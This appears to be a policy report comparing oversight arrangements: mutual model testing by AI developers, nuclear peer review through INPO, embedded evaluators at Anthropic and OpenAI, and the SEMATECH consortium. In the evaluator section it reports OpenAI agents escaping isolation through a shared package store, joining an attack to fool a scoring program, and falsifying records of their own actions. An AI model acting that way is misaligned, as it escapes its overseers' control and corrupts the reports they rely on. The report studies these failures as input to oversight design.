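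Rivals might also go easy on each other if they expect to test each other repeatedly, since a harsh report invites one in return. Developers could weaken this incentive by testing in a circle, so that no company tests its own tester. They could also publish their methods in advance, including how they will report tests that find nothing. The institutes proposed something similar after their pilot.

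Secrecy is harder to deal with, because a tester would learn what a competitor's unreleased model can do and roughly when it will appear. The developer could protect the weights by offering only an API, as in 2025, but the tester would then send its private test questions through the developer's servers. Unless the developer agreed not to keep the questions, it could train on them and make the next test worthless.

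The tester could also run the test badly, for the same reasons that OpenAI's models had trouble with Anthropic's software. OpenAI suggests more standardized test software, and help from the developer's own engineers would solve many of the same problems, but both would make the check less independent. The mathematics pilot suggests that each side should first run the test in its own way, and that they should compare code only after recording the results. That way, they can see where their results differ and work out why.

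Finally, testing each other's models takes developers a lot of work. If six developers each tested all the others' models, every round of releases would need 30 tests, compared with six if each model had one outside tester. Bowman and colleagues expect closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing because they take so much organising. They prefer to publish test materials that anyone can use, and Anthropic has since released Petri, an open-source tool for automated audits. A developer can run Petri without showing a competitor anything, but the developer then chooses the scenarios and judges the results itself.

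## Peer review and lent staff in nuclear power: INPO

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models from outside, which reveals little about how a company trains its staff or handles its mistakes. The companies that run US nuclear power stations have gone much further. Although separately owned, they have inspected one another's plants since 1979 through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded together.

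### A warning that never reached the operators

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. The valve sits on the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure of the reactor's cooling water. Water was escaping through the valve, but the level in the pressurizer rose, as if the reactor had too much water. Apparently for that reason, the operators interfered with the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty, recalls the event in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. The accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, began almost exactly the same way 18 months later.

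Davis-Besse escaped serious harm because it was running at only 9% power and the operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* lists the people who saw the danger. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which made the reactor, wrote in an internal memo that the same event at full power could well have damaged the fuel. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at another operator, the Tennessee Valley Authority, sent his own analysis to Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC, but neither told the other operators what to do.

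On 28 March 1979, the valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent a signal to close it. The operators cut the emergency flow of water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, which left much of the reactor core uncovered. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the core would not have been damaged if they had left the flow alone.

Sending a warning might not have been enough. At Three Mile Island, analysts without nuclear backgrounds sorted the reports from other plants, and a report could take months to reach the person responsible for training. The industry needed ways to spread lessons and to check that each plant had acted on them.

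### How the operators review each other

The World Association of Nuclear Operators' *our history* dates INPO's founding to December 1979. Every company that operates a US nuclear plant joined and has remained a member, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). INPO had 27 members in 2007, and their fees provided most of its $81.6 million budget. Executives from the member companies sit on the board, while a council of outsiders can only advise.

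About every two years, a team of 15 to 20 people evaluates each plant. The team includes INPO staff, people from other operators and a few from the plant's owner. They watch employees at work, including in simulated emergencies, and compare what they see with written objectives that often go beyond the legal requirements. Operators help write these objectives, but INPO makes the final decision, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington research institute.

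Many of INPO's reviewers are on loan from its members. About a third of its technical staff were on loan in 2007, typically for 18 to 24 months. Members also provided more than 600 people for short assignments in 2006, and a few INPO employees went to work at members' plants. Lent staff know how plants currently work, and they take home ideas from the places they visit. They may also share the industry's assumptions, or be lenient with a plant whose staff could soon be reviewing their own plant. INPO's permanent employees have no plant of their own to protect, which probably helps more with leniency than with shared assumptions.

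After each visit, the company receives a written list of strengths and "areas for improvement". It commits to specific corrections, and later teams check whether those corrections worked. INPO also privately gives the chief executive a grade for the plant, from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced safety margin). As of 2007, it had not given a 5 in more than a decade. Between visits, INPO monitors data from the plants. INPO's Jeff Place says in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) that companies can use these data to compare their plants with the rest of the industry.

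If a company does not respond, INPO can take the matter to the company's chief executive and then to its board, and can finally suspend its membership. According to the CSIS slides, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and a review by senior executives then gave it more authority. Pressure from INPO can lead to a change of leadership or a plant shutdown. As of 2007, INPO had never suspended a member, but suspension would have made it harder for the company to get insurance.

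The grades from INPO's ordinary evaluations also affect what a company pays for insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the operators own jointly. This insurer reads INPO's reports and covers damage to the plant and the cost of replacement electricity. Separate insurers cover liability for harm to others. They did not receive the reports in 1991, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

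INPO's analysis of events is the most direct remedy for what went wrong in 1977. Its staff review incidents from all the plants, pick out those that could happen elsewhere and warn the operators. They can be faster than the regulator. In February 1990, the NRC was drafting a notice about a type of relief valve that had caused problems at three plants, but INPO sent its warning first and the NRC dropped the notice.

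The NRC did this about 12 times in two years, while issuing about 90 notices a year. GAO objected because the NRC's notices are public and INPO's warnings are not, and it recommended that the NRC publish its notices anyway. INPO argued that publicity would make plant staff less candid and encourage companies to aim only for the legal minimum. That is plausible, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging how well INPO works.

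### The regulator behind the peer review

INPO has no legal power over its members. The NRC licenses plants, fines companies that break the rules and can order a reactor to shut down. Since 1990, its resident inspectors have had to read INPO's report on their plant and check whether it broadly agrees with their own findings. They may not keep the report or use it as a basis for regulatory action. This lets the NRC notice disagreements without relying on INPO's work.

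The NRC and INPO have not always been so separate. In 1981, the NRC sent special teams to ten plants to examine how well their managers controlled safety. The next year it cut this to between three and six plants a year, because INPO was doing similar but more thorough evaluations. The teams were also meant to judge how effective INPO was, so the NRC gave up part of its check on INPO.

Reviewers who check similar things can miss the same problems. In the mid-1980s, equipment failures and operator errors disabled a cooling system at Davis-Besse, although one of the NRC's special teams had visited the plant in 1984. The NRC decided that its teams had focused too much on management and too little on equipment, and replaced them with detailed inspections of individual safety systems. INPO's evaluations were similar enough to the teams' reviews that they might have missed the same faults, though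 GAO does not say whether they did.

How far the NRC can rely on the industry's own checks is again in question. In March 2026, the NRC voted for changes that, together with other reforms, reduce its routine inspection hours by 38%. *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (NRC, 2026) justifies the reduction by citing the industry's improved performance. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* (Crowell, 2026) supports most of the proposals but says that INPO's work should complement the NRC's inspections, not replace them. *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* (Nilsen, 2026) quotes an NRC employee who said that inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find".

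As an invented example, suppose INPO and the NRC each miss 10% of serious faults. If their misses are independent, 1% of serious faults escape both. If half of each one's misses have a cause common to both, about 5% escape both. If the NRC simply accepts INPO's findings, 10% do.

### A safer industry, but not because of INPO alone

INPO reports large improvements since its early years.

| Measure | Early 1980s | 2007 |
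|---|---|---|
| Electricity produced, as a share of the maximum possible | 63% | Above 91% |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns per plant per year | 6 | None at most plants |
| Collective radiation dose | Baseline | About one seventh |
| Rate of industrial accidents among staff | Baseline | About one seventh |

The US has also had no accident like Three Mile Island since 1979. The Kemeny Commission judged from an earlier risk study that one such accident was to be expected in the first 400 or so reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). American plants have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years. At the old rate there would have been about ten more accidents, so having none is good evidence that the risk has fallen.

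It is much harder to say how much of this is due to INPO. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the best-known study of the institute, draws on well over a hundred interviews. It describes appalling safety practices before the accident and portrays INPO as a powerful force for change. Interviews can show why managers took INPO seriously, but not how the plants would have fared without it. Every operator joined, so there are no similar American plants outside INPO to compare them with.

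Several other things changed at the same time. The NRC reformed its regulation after the accident, and Crowell notes that emergency shutdowns and radiation doses kept falling under the inspection programme the NRC introduced in 2000. Companies replaced worn steam generators, and the Electric Power Research Institute, another industry body, wrote detailed guidance on inspecting them. INPO itself credits both with some of the improvement.

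The operators also had commercial reasons to improve. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), Place says that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Camacho also cites a 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effect and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The study supports giving INPO some of the credit, but its results came from a model, and reliable production only partly measures safety.

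### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor

Davis-Besse is the best-known case of the whole system failing to catch a danger in time. On 5 March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel found a cavity beside it. Acid had eaten through more than six and a half inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the reactor's high-pressure water. The lining held, although it was not designed for this. GAO (2004) called the incident the most serious safety issue at a US commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

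The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* attributes the damage to leaking cooling water. The water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Some of it leaked through cracks in the nozzles, and the acid corroded the lid. After a French plant found such cracks in 1991, American industry groups studied the risk. They concluded in 1993 that routine inspections would reveal any serious corrosion in time. The NRC agreed without independently verifying several of the main assumptions.

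One assumption was that leaking water would flash into steam and leave dry boric acid crystals, which do little harm to steel. Tests showed that wet boric acid could remove about four inches of steel a year, even when the leak was too small for the plant's instruments to measure. At that rate, acid could get through the lid in about 20 months, less than the usual interval between INPO evaluations. Some people at the NRC knew of the test results, but most of its staff did not.

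Other plants learned of the danger sooner. In early 2001, the Oconee plant in South Carolina found severe cracks, and the NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. By late November, every plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor except Davis-Besse had found cracks. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to delay its inspection until the plant's refuelling shutdown in the spring. The NRC began preparing an order to close the plant, but after FirstEnergy supplied more information, the NRC let it run until 16 February.

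FirstEnergy's staff had expected the problem to appear at other plants first, because theirs was relatively new. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the company admitted that its staff had failed to apply what the industry knew about boric acid. The NRC replied that the staff had taken the attitude that such cracking "can't happen".

INPO keeps its evaluations confidential, so the public does not know what its evaluators had noticed. The same magazine reported that there had been signs of corrosion since at least 1998, so at least one team probably visited while the damage was developing. The team may have overlooked the signs, or it may have warned FirstEnergy and been ignored, and these two possibilities call for different remedies.

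Some indirect evidence suggests a gap in what INPO looked for. It had run special reviews of steam generators since 1996 and of the vessels in another type of reactor since 2001, but it began reviews focused on boric acid corrosion only in 2003, after the discovery at Davis-Besse.

The regulator therefore shared the industry's mistaken belief that inspections would catch the corrosion in time. INPO probably shared it too, since it drew its reviewers and much of its knowledge from the same companies, but there is no public proof. The NRC had also weakened its ability to learn from events. *Lessons Learned Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary for the US Department of Energy, notes that the NRC had abolished its office for analysing operating experience in 1999. Still, the inspections the NRC had demanded led to the discovery of the hole. A regulator that relied entirely on the industry's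 judgement might not have demanded them.

This time the lesson spread quickly. In 2002, INPO told every operator to study the case, examine its attitude to safety and investigate any unexplained signs of damage. By 2007, every US plant had carried out these recommendations. INPO also warned its members that the underlying cause, putting production ahead of safety, might be a wider problem in the industry. Ideastream Public Media (2002) reported that the public learned of this warning through a leak to the New York Times.

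### Would this work for AI developers?

INPO's members pooled their reviewers, event reports and standards, while each kept its own plants and licence and remained fully responsible for its plants' safety. The industry became much safer, and INPO probably deserves some of the credit. But for nearly a decade, neither the peer reviews nor the regulator's reviews corrected the mistaken belief about corrosion. Whether AI developers could expect similar results depends on how far they share several conditions that helped INPO.

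**Few members.** INPO is small enough for its members' chief executives to meet and compare their results. There are even fewer frontier developers, which should make a similar body easier to organise. But INPO can choose reviewers from more than two dozen companies, whereas an AI developer's reviewers would nearly always come from a close rival. It would also be harder to get every developer to join. Several, including xAI and Mistral, are not part of the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, and China's developers answer to a different government.

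The nuclear industry now has a similar problem with newcomers. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that new companies have not yet seen the benefits and tend to regard INPO as more red tape.

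**A common reputation.** The title of Rees's book refers to how an accident at one plant can ruin the business of all the others. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Germany closed its nuclear plants and hopes for a revival in the US faded. In a blog post sharply critical of the NRC, Devanney adds that the Price-Anderson Act, a federal liability law, in effect made the operators insure each other. AI developers only partly share a reputation. A catastrophe might turn the public against all of them, but after a smaller incident customers can switch to a competitor. No comparable law makes AI developers pay for each other's accidents.

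**Little direct competition** is the condition that fits AI developers worst. For much of INPO's history, most electricity companies served separate regions, so a visiting engineer would learn few commercially useful secrets. Some now compete, and INPO's members agree not to use shared information for commercial advantage. Frontier developers compete for the same customers and researchers, so lending reviewers would raise the same secrecy problem as testing a rival's unreleased model. The reviewers might also learn how the model was trained. Lending staff to a central body would expose fewer secrets than lending them directly to a competitor, especially if they reviewed only a few areas of work. Developers could also rely on independent assessors who do not work for a rival.

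Operators listen to INPO partly because the NRC can close a plant, as it threatened to do at Davis-Besse. No US agency has the same licensing power over frontier AI models. Supporters of a proposed AI standards authority hope it would fill part of this gap. Insurance also gives INPO leverage, but AI developers can release models without insurance, so a bad grade would matter less to them.

**Agreement on what good work looks like.** Nuclear operators can count emergency shutdowns and measure radiation doses, and avoiding a shutdown also saves them money. AI developers have no equally established measures of safe operation. Some safeguards lose them customers or delay a release, so a poor grade might not persuade a chief executive that safety is good for business.

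These differences suggest starting with practical matters on which rivals have little reason to disagree, such as protecting model weights, isolating test networks and reporting near misses. A lent engineer could ask for proof that a test network had no internet connection, without seeing the model inside it. At Irregular, that request might have exposed the open connection before the first intrusion, but only if the engineer had insisted on testing the connection, since all four developers already believed the network was closed.

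## Independent evaluators placed inside AI companies

Reviews by outside organisations that build no frontier models raise fewer secrecy concerns than reviews by staff on loan from a rival developer. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let such organisations work inside their companies as embedded evaluators. By December, both had signed agreements, on quite different terms.

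### The September pledges

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the first pledge in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that developers should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, and he proposed three steps. The first is for every frontier developer to give a team of outsiders ongoing, employee-like access. The second is for companies in democratic countries to coordinate, though parts of this would need legal help from governments. The third is coordination with authoritarian states.

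The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess whether its models behave as intended. They would examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei considers this the key to verifying any agreement to slow down. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, though bank supervisors are backed by legal powers that AI evaluators lack.

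Anthropic committed to the first step of its plan, giving independent evaluators employee-like access, without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that such evaluators were a good idea and that OpenAI would have them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

### What the agreements allow

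The terms of publication were hard to settle. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and disclose redactions and limits on access.

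The next day, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, although it will try to share details when the need is strong enough. Architecture can matter for safety. For example, a model designed to do more of its reasoning without writing it down would be harder to monitor.

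METR is the only organisation with this level of access. Anthropic also has two lower tiers of access, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

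OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, sets out Apollo's terms. The table compares them with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Duration | Continuing | Four months |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
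| Publication | METR decides, and Anthropic has no veto | Two agreed reports |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion |
| Can the evaluator object publicly? | Yes, without revealing what Anthropic removed | It can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for working against their developers, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may not redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

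thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. That seems right for Apollo, which has a fixed task, a fixed period and a selection of data, whereas an employee can follow a problem into an area nobody had planned to examine. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase. It has also admitted more organisations than Anthropic has at its highest tier, so it may gain some variety in exchange for giving each one less access.

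### Six days at OpenAI

The most detailed public example of such work predates the pledges. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders investigate how its agents had behaved during the Hugging Face breach. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in all. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the three took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

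OpenAI gave the evaluators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted to a message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. The evaluators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems. They also could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

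They reached three main conclusions:

- About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other found a way to communicate through a shared store of software packages. About 700 of them joined the attack.
- Many agents had received hacking tasks with no valid solution, and they worked together to fool the program that would score them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Stealing the answers was a lesser motive, if it was one at all.
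- In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The cases that the investigators found were small tests, but larger falsifications might be harder to detect.

The return visits greatly improved the evidence. At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of an intrusion. When they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied almost 1,200, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them, and estimated from the results that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. If they had left after two days, they would have had to rely on OpenAI's narrower selection.

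Wijk and colleagues could read only a small part of this material, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was analysing, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had been deceptive. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate lies but could not rule them out. Goel and colleagues found that models favour similar models, which is a further reason for concern. A model from another company would have been more independent, but using one could have exposed OpenAI's secrets to a competitor.

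The investigation's scope was also narrow. OpenAI set the dates and agreed with the investigators on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its remedies were adequate. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes what METR thinks a thorough investigation needs, including the ability to run every model involved and search the training data, neither of which METR could do at OpenAI.

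OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, and it limited the investigators to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators judged that, apart from the removals they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air crashes.

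### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Outside investigators need company employees who will answer their questions. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed him and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

Korbak and Balesni both linked their dismissals to contacts with evaluators. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR, Korbak says OpenAI blamed the way he had communicated with METR. He says it told him this only orally and gave no details. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he adds that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this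 as an accusation that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. Wang, by contrast, says the stated reason for her dismissal was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she had tried to have that access removed.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company denies that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It told NPR that each researcher had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

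The public evidence does not show who is right. Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR, but the two kept working together. On 22 October, METR published a three-week test of OpenAI's systems for monitoring its agents, and in November OpenAI chose it as one of the four assessors.

The dismissals could still make other employees afraid to talk, and OpenAI's later rules may add to that fear. According to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, a second-hand account of an NPR report, assessors can have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. They must involve management before speaking to anyone else, and they cannot read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the industry has no established standards for this work and that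 assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from mistaken remarks, but it lets the company delay or weaken a finding that rests on one employee's word. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least say so. Anthropic's rule is simpler for staff to follow. They may tell METR what they would tell a colleague working on the same risks, apart from the listed exceptions.

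### Money, careers and access

METR does not depend on developers for income. Its policy is to take no payment from them for its assessments, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in the previous six months. Free use of developers' models would be harder to replace. At the rate of the Hugging Face investigation, 250 days of work would require about $17 million worth of model use, nearly a quarter of the amount raised. Most evaluations would need far less, but a developer could still seriously limit what METR can check by ending free use.

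A developer can also end an evaluator's access, which gives the evaluator a reason to be lenient. METR has nevertheless published unwelcome findings. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR concluded that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the staff survey Anthropic had relied on. Anthropic later gave METR more access than any other evaluator. When Anthropic redacted five passages in another risk report, METR (2026) judged the redactions reasonable but suggested a more accurate label for one. Still, the admission about wording in the Hugging Face report suggests that the pressure to be lenient has some effect.

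Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their evaluators, so either could decline to renew a harsh evaluator's agreement. According to Clubic, Anthropic requires that evaluators own no shares in the company and do not depend on it for money or operations. This requirement does not cover career moves between evaluators and AI companies. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and people also move from evaluators to AI companies. Korbak was at the UK AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo when they led an influential 2025 paper on monitoring the reasoning of AI models. Like the reviewers lent to INPO, former employees bring inside knowledge but may share the company's assumptions. Evaluators who hope to work for the company may also avoid offending it.

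### One evaluator for several developers

METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the companies share some of its methods and experience while keeping their models, training and decisions separate. There is some evidence that this helps. METR staff spent three weeks attacking the agent-monitoring systems at each company and found several new weaknesses both times. Redwood helped with the work at OpenAI.

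Confidentiality limits how much one developer can learn from METR's work at another. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team is doing. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it could stop METR from noticing that two companies have the same problem.

Nobody has reported that relying on METR caused a failure at both companies, but METR could overlook the same danger at both or leak the sensitive information it holds from each. In 2026, attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

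Developers could reduce the first risk by using different evaluators, rotating them or having several at once. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a danger exists at two developers, and each of two evaluators, A and B, has a 10% chance of being unable to recognise it. Suppose also that an evaluator that cannot recognise the danger at one developer cannot recognise it at the other, and that A's blind spots are independent of B's.

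| Arrangement | Chance that a given developer's evaluators miss the danger | Chance that it goes unnoticed at both |
|---|---|---|
| A at both developers | 10% | 10% |
| A at one, B at the other | 10% | 1% |
| A and B swap after a year | 10% in the first year, 1% after the swap | 1% |
| A and B at both throughout | 1% | 1% |

Placing both evaluators at every company works best but takes twice as many people. As with INPO and the NRC, the benefit would shrink if the two evaluators shared blind spots, for example because they used the same standard tests.

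Rotation costs less and gives evaluators less time to become attached to the company. But each newcomer has to learn how the developer works, and the Hugging Face investigators were still revising their account on their third visit. Replacing part of a team at a time would preserve some of that knowledge.

OpenAI's four assessors have mostly different tasks, so they can back each other up less than four assessors with the same task could. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Dividing the work lets them examine more, but if Transluce overlooks a gap in those tests, the others may not be checking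 for it.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, because reading its internal documents alone would take most of their time. He notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, whose staff rotate. He still prefers six evaluators to none, but would treat Anthropic's arrangement as a pilot.

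### Public money and legal access

Governments could pay for more evaluators or lend their own. There seems to be no public record of a secondment between a frontier developer and a government AI institute. The closest equivalents are METR's three-week stays, after which its staff returned to METR, which does not build frontier models.

Public funding would make evaluators less dependent on donors and on free use of developers' models, and a public body could assign evaluators so that developers don't choose their own. But public funding would bring other pressures, since a government can cut the budget or may want its country's companies to stay ahead. Developers could also still refuse access to publicly funded evaluators.

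Only a legal duty would prevent that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei makes embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI cites as a reason for its November agreements, is voluntary.

Courts could also place evaluators inside AI companies. American courts sometimes appoint independent monitors to check that a company obeys an order or settlement. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. If the case led to a monitor, OpenAI could not dismiss the monitor for an unwelcome report, though the monitor might be able to look only at matters that the order covered.

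## Joint research: SEMATECH and its AI counterparts

Besides hosting evaluators who check finished work, competing companies can do research together. The best-studied example is SEMATECH (short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology"), which American chip makers founded in 1987, when they were losing their market to Japanese competitors. Two funds for AI safety research pool money similarly, but on a much smaller scale.

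### How SEMATECH worked

SEMATECH had 14 members, including Intel, IBM, AT&T, Motorola and Texas Instruments. Each paid 1% of its chip revenue, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, according to *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996). The US Department of Defense roughly matched these payments, bringing SEMATECH's total funding to about $200 million a year. Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore, in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003), puts the total public contribution at about $850 million.

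SEMATECH could not design or sell chips, and members could still do any research they liked on their own. Members lent it about 220 of its 400 technical staff, who each spent 6 to 30 months at its site in Austin, Texas. It therefore needed rivals to send good people and let them talk. In the National Academies' *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration*, former SEMATECH chairman William Spencer recalls an engineer whose company had told her to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet". He adds that members had to reward people when they came back, or competitors would hire them. Executives at member companies later told GAO that the loans had been an effective way to bring useful knowledge back to their companies.

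SEMATECH originally planned to run two production lines, using memory-chip technology from IBM and AT&T. Moore says this did not work well. Some members expected to receive the next generation of technology, while others wanted joint research on manufacturing. SEMATECH also found that it could do little to improve a manufacturing process without running a factory at full volume. The members' secrecy probably contributed to the problems, although Moore does not mention it as a cause.

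In 1989, SEMATECH decided to concentrate on the machines and materials its members bought from other companies, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *SEMATECH semiconductor manufacturing equipment development*. GAO's *SEMATECH's Efforts to Strengthen the U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (1990) reports that SEMATECH raised the share of its budget spent on outside research from 20% to 60%. Every member needed better machines, and most American suppliers were too small to develop them alone. A member could help a supplier without revealing its own chip designs, so the members could cooperate on equipment and still compete on products.

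This change also helped companies outside SEMATECH, which could benefit from better machines without having paid to develop them. SEMATECH therefore at first barred suppliers from selling jointly developed equipment to non-members for a year, but it suspended the rule in 1991 after suppliers and non-members objected strongly. Equipment research was the easiest to share, but not every member wanted it. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that SEMATECH was giving cash to equipment companies instead of developing processes for more advanced chips.

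### Less duplication or less research?

Irwin and Klenow considered two hypotheses about how SEMATECH had affected its members' total spending on research. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, members agree to pay for research that each would otherwise leave to others because competitors also benefit from it, so total spending rises. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, members stop paying separately for the same work, so total spending falls.

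The study compared research spending as a share of sales at SEMATECH members and non-members. It used the accounts of 71 American companies classed as chip makers, which gave 689 company-years between 1970 and 1993. Only six of the 14 members were in this sample. The comparison allowed for lasting differences between companies, industry-wide changes, each company's age and its spending in the previous year.

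SEMATECH membership was associated with a fall of roughly 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points in research spending as a share of sales. In 1991, the members in the sample spent $2.2 billion on research, or 10.6% of sales. If SEMATECH lowered that share by 1.4 points, they would have spent about $2.5 billion without it. The study's main estimate is therefore a reduction of about $300 million a year, even after counting what members paid into SEMATECH.

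Irwin and Klenow also give a simple model of the sharing hypothesis. Suppose 14 members of equal size each contribute 1% of sales and the government doubles the total. The joint research budget then equals 28% of one member's sales. If each dollar of joint research replaces θ dollars of a member's own research, then

Fall in each member's total research spending = (28θ − 1)% of its sales

where the 1 is the member's contribution. A fall of 1.4% implies that θ is about 0.086, so a dollar of joint research would replace less than nine cents of research at each company. Across all 14, however, it would replace about $1.20. Joint research can therefore save money even if each member finds most of it useless.

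Lower spending does not prove that members learned as much as before. If SEMATECH had led them to do less research, their spending would also have fallen. Irwin and Klenow's productivity figures were too erratic to settle the question. Members' profits rose relative to those of non-members, which fits the sharing hypothesis, but cutting useful research can also raise profits for a while. Of the five members that answered a short survey, two said SEMATECH had let them spend less by making their research more efficient, and three said their total spending had not changed.

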